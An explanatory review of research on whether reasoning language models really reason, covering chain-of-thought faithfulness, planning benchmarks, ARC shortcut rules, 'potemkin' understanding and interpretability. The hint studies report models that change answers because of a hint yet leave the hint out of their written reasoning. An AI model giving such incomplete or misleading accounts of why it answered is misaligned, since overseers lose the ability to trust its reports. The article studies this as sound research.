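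The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps looked like checks. When the researchers put mistakes into the earlier steps, a model could still give the wrong answer that followed from those mistakes, even with a correct check in its context.

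The same experiment shows that other steps do matter. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. If the text were only padding, the choice of which steps to delete shouldn't affect accuracy.

A step can also matter even if altering it alone doesn't change the answer. If 340 appears twice in a chain and someone alters one copy, the model can still read the other. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models often reach the correct answer even after an important step is changed, and attributes this to such redundancy. Zhao and colleagues' second measurement, with the earlier steps altered, partly corrects for this redundancy.

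A model can also notice a change to its reasoning and repair it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted the chains of thought of nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted a wrong calculation, an invented fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and let the model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, though less often when the change came near the start. They don't seem to have done so by ignoring their own text, because random or misleading insertions could make a chain more than three times as long, and the models often recovered after writing something like "wait" or "let me check".

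One of the changes supports the sceptics. Accuracy fell when another model paraphrased the chain so far without changing its meaning. A person could work from a fair paraphrase of their own notes, but these models seem to depend on the exact wording as well as the meaning. This fits Kambhampati's suggestion that the text works as a helpful addition to the prompt. However, the paraphrases also led to fewer expressions of doubt. Phrases like "Let me check" may prompt the model to check its work, in which case losing them could have reduced accuracy.

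### Reasons the text leaves out

Researchers also test whether a model's chain of thought mentions something known to have influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, they look for any mention of the hint in its reasoning.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that changed their answers, published as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints 39% of the time in that test and 74.8% of the time in its own repeat. The newer test used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may also have changed in between. The 36-point gap makes it hard to treat either figure as a fixed property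 of R1. Even at the higher rate, R1 left out the hint in about a quarter of the answers it had influenced.

Reasoning models do better on this test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that they mention such cues significantly more often than other models, and suggest that training with rule-based rewards may encourage this. But Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at NYU and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of reinforcement learning encouraging models to describe their reasoning accurately are "not very high".

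When a model uses a hint but leaves it out of its written reasoning, the reasoning is an incomplete account of why the model gave its answer, but it can still have affected that answer. Suppose the prompt says a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model writes a plausible argument for C without mentioning the professor, then answers C. The argument may well have produced the answer, even though the model would not have written it without the hint.

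Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found a way to measure this. They removed the hint from the question but gave the model the chain of thought it had written when the hint was there. The effect of the text alone is then

P(C | no hint, chain written with hint) − P(C | no hint, chain written without hint)

If the first probability is 35% and the second is 10%, the text accounts for 25 percentage points of the hint's influence. With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even for chains that the researchers had classed as not mentioning the hint. They also added the hint to the question while keeping the old chain, and the effect was often about as large. The hint therefore influenced answers both through the text and independently of it.

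They conclude that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than false. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions, but the other two stayed below 50%. All three rarely mentioned hints hidden in the formatting, however many attempts they had. The automated judge that decided which chains mentioned the hint found only 31% of the real mentions, so some chains classed as not mentioning it may have mentioned the professor. This weakens the evidence that a hint can work through text that never refers to it.

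### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that intermediate text improves accuracy, but they dispute the belief that people can read it as reasoning. Their position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, which also proposed the idea of learned additions to the prompt, was presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They rely on the maze results and on the point that training usually rewards only the final answer. They add that models learn from human writing, so a model may write "aha" or "wait" whether or not anything inside it corresponds to these words. They conclude that plausible reasoning is not a good reason to trust an answer.

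Kambhampati and his co-authors consider the mistake harmful. In an experiment by members of the group, people who couldn't check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. Making the text readable may also reduce accuracy. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains, and according to the paper, its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it on carefully chosen English text. The group would rather let the text take whatever form helps the model, even if it isn't words, and have people or programs check the solution.

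The advice to check the solution is sound whatever the text means, but the point about "aha" is more doubtful. The paper argues that the word can't mark a sudden insight, because the only difference between the model before and after it is one more token in the context. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to estimate which answer each model would give as it wrote. Backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost only in responses where this estimate shifted sharply.

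Boppana and colleagues also found much text that fits the sceptics' description. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the models had settled on an answer long before their text showed it, and stopping them early saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, it saved at most 30%. The same model's reasoning can apparently be padding or useful working, depending on how hard the question is. This may explain part of the conflict between the other experiments, since models will write many steps that don't affect the answer when tested on problems they could nearly solve without written reasoning.

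Dots add no sequential steps, so a model that solves a long sequential problem by writing must put information about its progress into the words it chooses. People could misread this information or be unable to read it at all. William Merrill, who worked on the experiment with dots, told Quanta Magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." Kambhampati and colleagues take the same position, which is more cautious than their paper's title suggests.

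### Open models and hidden chains

Bubeck complained that sceptical results come from obsolete models. He was talking about Apple's puzzles, but the complaint also applies to some of these experiments. Many used small models, and the maze models were tiny and had never seen ordinary language. The complaint applies less to the evidence for decorative steps, which Zhao and colleagues found in Kimi-K2.6, a large model from 2026. Hidden computation has become easier to find in newer models. Filler didn't help the commercial models of 2023, but it nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's score.

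Researchers outside the leading companies can't repeat most of these tests on those companies' best models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought, and researchers can't alter steps they can't see. For its solution to the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought that two human experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another of the company's models. Bubeck described this to Quanta Magazine as the chain of thought and said that anyone could "just go and look at it". A summary like this may explain the proof well, but it can't show which words the model relied on.

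For open reasoning models, there is good evidence that the chain as a whole causes the answer when the problem is hard. For example, accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues replaced finished chains with filler. The evidence doesn't support the same claim about every step, even in the largest open models. The claim about meaning holds in some cases, such as DeepSeek V3's equations, and fails in others, such as the swapped mazes and the missing hints, so a reader can't assume it for any given chain. For the leading closed models, the public evidence firmly supports only the claim about accuracy.

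## Whether reasoning models plan

Plans are easier to judge than chains of thought because a program can check a plan without anyone interpreting the text that came before it. In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. This definition covers only the result, so a solver can sometimes meet it without foresight, just as a person can get out of a maze by keeping one hand on the wall.

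### A planning task

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a delivery truck. One file lists the possible actions, what each requires and what it changes. Driving, for instance, requires a road between two cities and changes the truck's location. A second file lists the trucks, parcels and cities, the starting state and the goal. A program called a planner searches for a plan, and another called a validator checks it action by action.

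Blocksworld is the block-stacking puzzle that Kambhampati's group disguised with words like "attack" and "crave". A robot hand can hold one block at a time and take only a block with nothing on top of it. Its four actions are lifting a block off another, picking one up from the table, putting one down on the table, and placing one on another block.

Suppose the goal is a tower with A at the bottom, B in the middle and C on top. The three blocks start in different stacks. A stands on the table with two blocks on top of it, B has none on top, and C has three. The hand first has to move five blocks out of the way, which takes two actions each. A can then stay where it is, while B and C take two actions each to add to the tower. The total is

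2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions

No plan can be shorter, because seven blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. Finding this plan requires almost no foresight, since the hand can clear the stacks in any order. If B and C were in the same stack, the order would matter more, because a hand that put C on the table to reach B would have to pick C up again later.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

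Kambhampati's group began testing language models on such tasks in 2022. Results on its benchmark, PlanBench, became the main evidence that the models couldn't plan. The benchmark's Blocksworld puzzles are small, with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 actions, according to Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-4 still solved only about a third of them. Kambhampati's group concluded that language models can't work out how actions change the world and instead retrieve something that resembles a plan.

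In 2024 the group tested OpenAI's o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of a set of puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks. After this, the dispute was more about how large planning tasks could get before models failed than about whether models could solve them at all.

### The collapse on Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets big enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made larger one piece at a time. One was Blocksworld. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In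 the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to move again to end up on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

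M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, made no real difference.

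Some of the river crossings were impossible. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under these rules. The Decoder reports that Lawsen intended the reply as a joke and that it contains many mistakes, but this objection is correct. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those crossings and added that most models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

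*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on river-crossing puzzles that have a solution. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes almost 200 trips, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The longer puzzle is easier because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

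Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers, but this can't explain most of the collapse. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out towers of more than 12 or 13 disks. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, yet the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at around eight disks.

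Other critics objected that the models had no tools. In a few trials, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk tower, which takes 32,767 moves, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that o4-mini without tools sometimes called solvable crossings "logically impossible". When it could run code, it tested its first plan for 20 pairs, which failed, and then found another that worked. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compare writing such a program to using software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. The comparison is fair when judging what a model can do alone, but not when judging what an agent can do.

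The models may have known how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but made slips while writing out the moves, which would explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help. *A model of errors in transformers*, a 2026 paper, supports this explanation. In its experiment, the disks had random labels so that models couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed, and the paper reports that the decline matched what an accumulation of small random errors would produce.

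But the rate of slips can't have been constant in Apple's tests. A model that typically goes wrong around move 40 should get through the 31 moves of a five-disk tower less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that tower almost every time. The models must have made more slips per move as the tower grew. People do this too. The AI critic Gary Marcus sides with Apple in his essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but concedes that many people fail with eight disks.

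It is unclear whether newer models still collapse on these puzzles. Bubeck says that models since GPT-5.5 no longer do, but he has not published a rerun to support this. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested slightly older models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and still found sudden drops in accuracy.

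A sudden drop in accuracy as puzzles get harder is weak evidence of pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues expected real reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. But a solver who knows the Tower of Hanoi algorithm perfectly and gets one move in a thousand wrong would complete 60% of nine-disk towers, 36% of ten-disk towers and less than 2% of twelve-disk towers.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) includes tests of two models released after GPT-5.5 (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol) on a different task that requires up to 255 levels of reasoning. At that depth, both models were almost always right with tools and almost never right without them. Bubeck may be correct about Apple's puzzles, but newer models' accuracy still collapses on some long tasks without tools.

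### Competition tasks

Planning researchers have compared their programs in international competitions since 1998. Corrêa and colleagues took eight kinds of task from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new examples of each, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools and one attempt per task, and a validator checked every plan. Three conventional planners got 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, regardless of its length.

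Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners and a winner at the 2023 competition, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA, a planner that researchers often use for comparison. GPT-4.1 had solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none.

The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string of characters, which doesn't affect the planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 231 and GPT-5 to 152, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93.

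| Task (45 of each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: coordinate vehicles exploring a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 |
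| Sokoban: push boxes to marked places | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu. Plans for these tasks repeat the same few actions many times, and Corrêa and colleagues consider such plans a particular strength of the models. Scorpion Maidu did better on four of the other six kinds of task. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners to use for each kind would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did.

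A model may need only a fixed procedure to solve a repetitive task. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, which always works but can take many unnecessary steps. Sokoban is harder to solve this way, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The 15 Sokoban tasks that Gemini solved are therefore probably better evidence than its perfect score on Spanner that it considers the consequences of its actions.

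Gemini's reasoning showed that, even with the names scrambled, it often recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their rules, so it may have remembered similar puzzles. It never identified the other four kinds of task. Scrambling lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the rest. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen less on the kinds it recognized.

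These results are a problem for Kambhampati's hypothesis, which predicts that models will do much worse without familiar wording. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks when the names changed, as predicted, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. A defender could say that Gemini retrieves patterns of rules rather than patterns of words, but a pattern that applies to new tasks with hundreds of objects and meaningless names is hard to distinguish from a method for solving them.

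The models also wrote long plans correctly, many with more than 200 steps. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift. To have an even chance of completing a plan of that length, a solver that can't recover from mistakes needs about a 99.96% chance of getting each step right. This is one success among many attempts, so GPT-5's usual reliability may be lower, but it shows that length alone no longer prevented a correct answer.

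Conventional planners still need far fewer computing resources. They run on a single processor core and typically solve a task in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues also say that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

### Shortest plans

A team at Google DeepMind came to a more favourable conclusion about short plans in April 2026. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks like the one with A, B and C. In most of them, each tower contained at most one target block, and the bottom block of the new tower already stood on the table. The shortest plan then has a length of

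2 × (number of blocks on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

The model received a shuffled list of facts, such as "b7 is on b4", rather than a picture, and had to work out from it how the blocks were stacked. In one of the easiest tasks, it had to put one block on another, with seven blocks on top of the first and three on top of the second. Gemini found the shortest plan, which was to move those ten blocks out of the way and then put the first block on the second. Each move took two actions, so the plan had 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

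The paper's detailed results are less impressive than the claim in its summary that language models "track theoretical optimality limits with near-perfect precision" while classical search programs fail as the tasks grow.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Valid plans by Gemini 3 Pro | Shortest possible plans by Gemini 3 Pro | Valid plans by LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More and more targets, one per tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
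| Taller and taller towers, one target | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| More targets and more, taller towers | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Two targets per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Gemini failed on most tasks in every set, so "near-perfect precision" can describe only the plans that worked. Even some of those were longer than necessary, including one in the first set that took 456 actions when 268 would have been enough. The main text reports a success rate of about 58% for both the first and last sets, but the detailed results list valid plans for only 33% of tasks in the first set and 36% in the last. Both give the same figures for tasks solved in the fewest possible actions, 21% in the first set and 10% in the last.

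The comparison with planners is also less favourable to Gemini than it looks. Bohnet and colleagues stopped the planners after 60 seconds, whereas Corrêa and colleagues gave them 30 minutes, so LAMA might have solved more tasks with extra time. The other planner, which guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, almost never finished. Both planners are built to handle any formally described task, whereas a short program that cleared each target and then built the tower would produce the shortest plan for every task in the first set almost instantly.

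The set with two targets per tower tests whether Gemini can do more than follow such a recipe. In these tasks, the hand can save two actions by moving the upper target straight to the new tower instead of putting it on the table first, but only if the new tower is ready for it. Gemini solved about the same share of these tasks as of the first set, but only 5 of its 18 valid plans were as short as possible. The others were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model can apply the best strategy when the towers are separate but falls back on a less efficient one when they depend on each other.

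They also looked for signs of how Gemini finds its plans. On the tasks it solved, Gemini wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, regardless of that plan's length. They take this as evidence that the model simulates the task step by step. The constant ratio fits that explanation, but a model that drafted the plan one action at a time, without comparing alternatives, would probably show the same pattern. A model that searched among possible plans might well need more tokens per step on larger tasks.

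The evidence that Gemini doesn't depend on the familiar puzzle is stronger. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the first three sets as exercises in moving points around an abstract network, with no mention of blocks, towers or a hand. Gemini solved 41 of the 124 rewritten tasks and 43 of the originals. It can therefore apply its strategy to an unfamiliar description, though the strategy is simple and often fails on large tasks.

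### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Planning can also mean that a model settles on something to write later and chooses the words in between to lead up to it. This kind of planning would happen inside the network, without written reasoning, so a validator can't detect it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in rhyming couplets by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They supplied the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write such a line by improvising until the last word and then finding a rhyme, or by choosing "rabbit" first and writing towards it. The researchers had expected improvisation.

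They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. To test whether these features affected the second line, they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point. The model then wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

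The features therefore influenced the ending as well as predicting it. Changing them changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, since "like a starving" suits "rabbit" and "a powerful" suits "habit". The experiment is good evidence of planning in this second sense, but the plan reached only a few words ahead and had a single goal. Unlike Sokoban, choosing a rhyme doesn't require keeping track of how each action changes what can be done next, so the result is not much evidence about whether the model could solve a formal planning task.

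A model can also carry information about a later word without planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that whatever helps a model choose the current word may also be useful for later words. For example, a model writing about carrots may represent "rabbit" because the two words are associated. This explanation became much less likely for the couplet once the researchers had changed its ending by changing the feature, especially with "green", which the model had no reason to represent.

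Other models don't always plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) found that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, improvised on the rhyming task. When it wrote programs, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One test relies on the English rule that the next word determines the choice between "a" and "an". A model that is about to write "accountant" should already represent that word when it writes "an". The larger models had features for the coming word, and these features caused them to choose the right article. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the largest seldom shaped the line far in advance to fit it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning may depend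 on its size or its training, but outside researchers can't test this because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters.

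## Whether correct answers rest on a model of the subject

A model may solve a problem because it has grasped how the subject works, or because it has found a shortcut that happens to give the right answer. A validator's acceptance of a plan doesn't show which. To find out, researchers ask the model to use the same knowledge in another way, or they examine the network's internal workings.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

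In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles meant to measure abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on one set of these puzzles, which prompted claims that models now reasoned abstractly as people do.

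Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute wanted to know which rules the models were using. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 simpler puzzles in the same style, each built around an idea such as "inside and outside". The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples without capturing that idea, or didn't fit the examples.

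In one puzzle, the grid is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. That was o3's rule, but Claude's was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. Claude could sort the colours because the models received the grids as numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In the row 3, 5, 8, every value appears once and the second smallest is 5, which is also in the middle. If the row were 5, 3, 8, Claude's rule would still return 5, but the right answer would be 3.

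With the ability to run code, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people solved in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The comparison with people is rough because the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave for correct answers, and because people saw pictures rather than digits, so the colours had no numerical order. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they received digits. Beger and colleagues reply that the claims about humanlike reasoning were based on scores from digits, so those are the scores to examine.

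When the models received pictures instead, their scores understated how often they had worked out the rule. o3 produced the correct grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini produced the correct grid for 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could identify the change and still fail to draw the result.

A model might not have used the rule it stated, but its grid matched that rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined. However, when each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its stated rule stayed in the same category for only about 55% of them. Quanta Magazine wrote that the models' behaviour looked like "just gaming the system". That seems harsh, because the researchers found no such fault in nearly three-quarters of o3's correct answers.

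Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids so that a model would be less likely to pass through a lucky shortcut. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It did worst on puzzles about counting and about whether things are the same or different. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

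That last result is hard to interpret. A model that had worked out every rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9^10). But a model with a 63% chance of getting each grid right, whatever the puzzle, would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The models therefore seem to apply some rules reliably and others only occasionally.

### Explaining an idea and using it

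A model may also be using a shortcut if it can explain an idea but can't apply it. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft". *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in an argument about exams.

An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a subject. It still works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly, so one question can reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues express this formally. Let f be an interpretation of a concept, which labels every possible definition or example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation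 f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Keystone questions are ones that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. A model might answer them correctly without understanding it, for example by defining a haiku correctly and then writing one with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. If models can do this, exams designed for people aren't valid tests of what models understand.

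Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology to measure how often models can define a concept but not use it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example to a specification, and 40% when asked to edit one. When asked to recognize examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published failure rate for this task is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, would count as 100%.

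The main weakness of the test is that no people took it. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a haiku has understood it, but people also memorize definitions they can't use, and nobody knows how often people would fail these tasks. Some answers are also matters of judgement. For the psychological biases, the examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided which biases the posts showed. A definition may also be too easy a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by also requiring several correct classifications, and found that models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This check addresses the last objection well, but not the lack of human results.

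In another test, models wrote an example of a concept and then, in a separate session, judged whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. R1 still failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. So its mistakes may be more like a person's consistent misunderstanding than GPT-4o's are, though the tasks differed too much to be sure.

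*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reverses Dennett's phrase to describe models that can explain a procedure perfectly but can't carry it out reliably. Zhang calls this "split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to the design of language models. Zhang argues that a network's weights alone can't carry out exact symbolic calculation, so the model has to store patterns instead. Zhang also argues that models learn both the description of a method and a worked example of it as text to predict, so learning to write the description doesn't teach them to follow the method.

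GPT-5, also a language model, wrote out a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools, which suggests that the design of language models isn't the whole problem. Part of the gap that Zhang describes probably came from small errors that accumulated, or from models that had to answer without writing out their steps.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, looked for the same gap in five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 400 of the original ARC puzzles and asked the models to use each rule in five ways:

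- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual form. The models passed all five tasks on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

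Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time. Much of the rest may come from inconsistency between attempts. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given all five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Without the task of making up a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Asking for the rule in different forms therefore exposed few more failures than repeating the same question.

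Beger and colleagues see stronger evidence in the cases where a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong. The program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time, so the model had usually contradicted its own rule. But a low figure is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The models also did each task in a new session, without seeing the program, and may have inferred a different rule the second time.

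The usual score does not fully measure how well a model can use a rule. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles in the usual form than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%), but it passed all five tasks nearly twice as often (39% against 21%).

Trap questions can give better evidence of a shortcut than ordinary mistakes do. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes trap calculations in which the standard method no longer applies, much as the simple formula for a pendulum fails when the swings are large. The researchers worked out in advance which numbers a model would get if it used the standard method anyway. Several models gave exactly those numbers, including seven of the nine setups in the clearest case. Careless slips would be very unlikely to produce them. Letting the models reason first reduced these errors but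 didn't eliminate them. Still, 42% of answers were correct even on the hardest kind of trap, where a model had to notice that an approximation had stopped being valid.

### From symptoms to a diagnosis

Looking inside a network can show whether a correct answer came from a shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann describe how researchers trace an answer back through a model's features. They train a second network to reproduce the model's calculations with units that are mostly inactive and that each tend to stand for one concept. The effects of these units add up, so the researchers can calculate how much each one contributes to a later one:

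contribution = activity of the earlier unit × strength of the connection

The resulting graph has millions of links, and the researchers keep only those that matter most for the answer. The second network only approximates the first, so the graph could be misleading. To test it, they suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes, as they did when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme.

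The same team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a medical case. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about and chose visual disturbances. This is a good answer because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. But the model could have given it without identifying preeclampsia, which the prompt never mentions, if it had learned that "visual disturbances" often appears in texts near words like "headache" and "pregnant".

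The graph showed that the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which then activated features for its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits the rival diagnosis.

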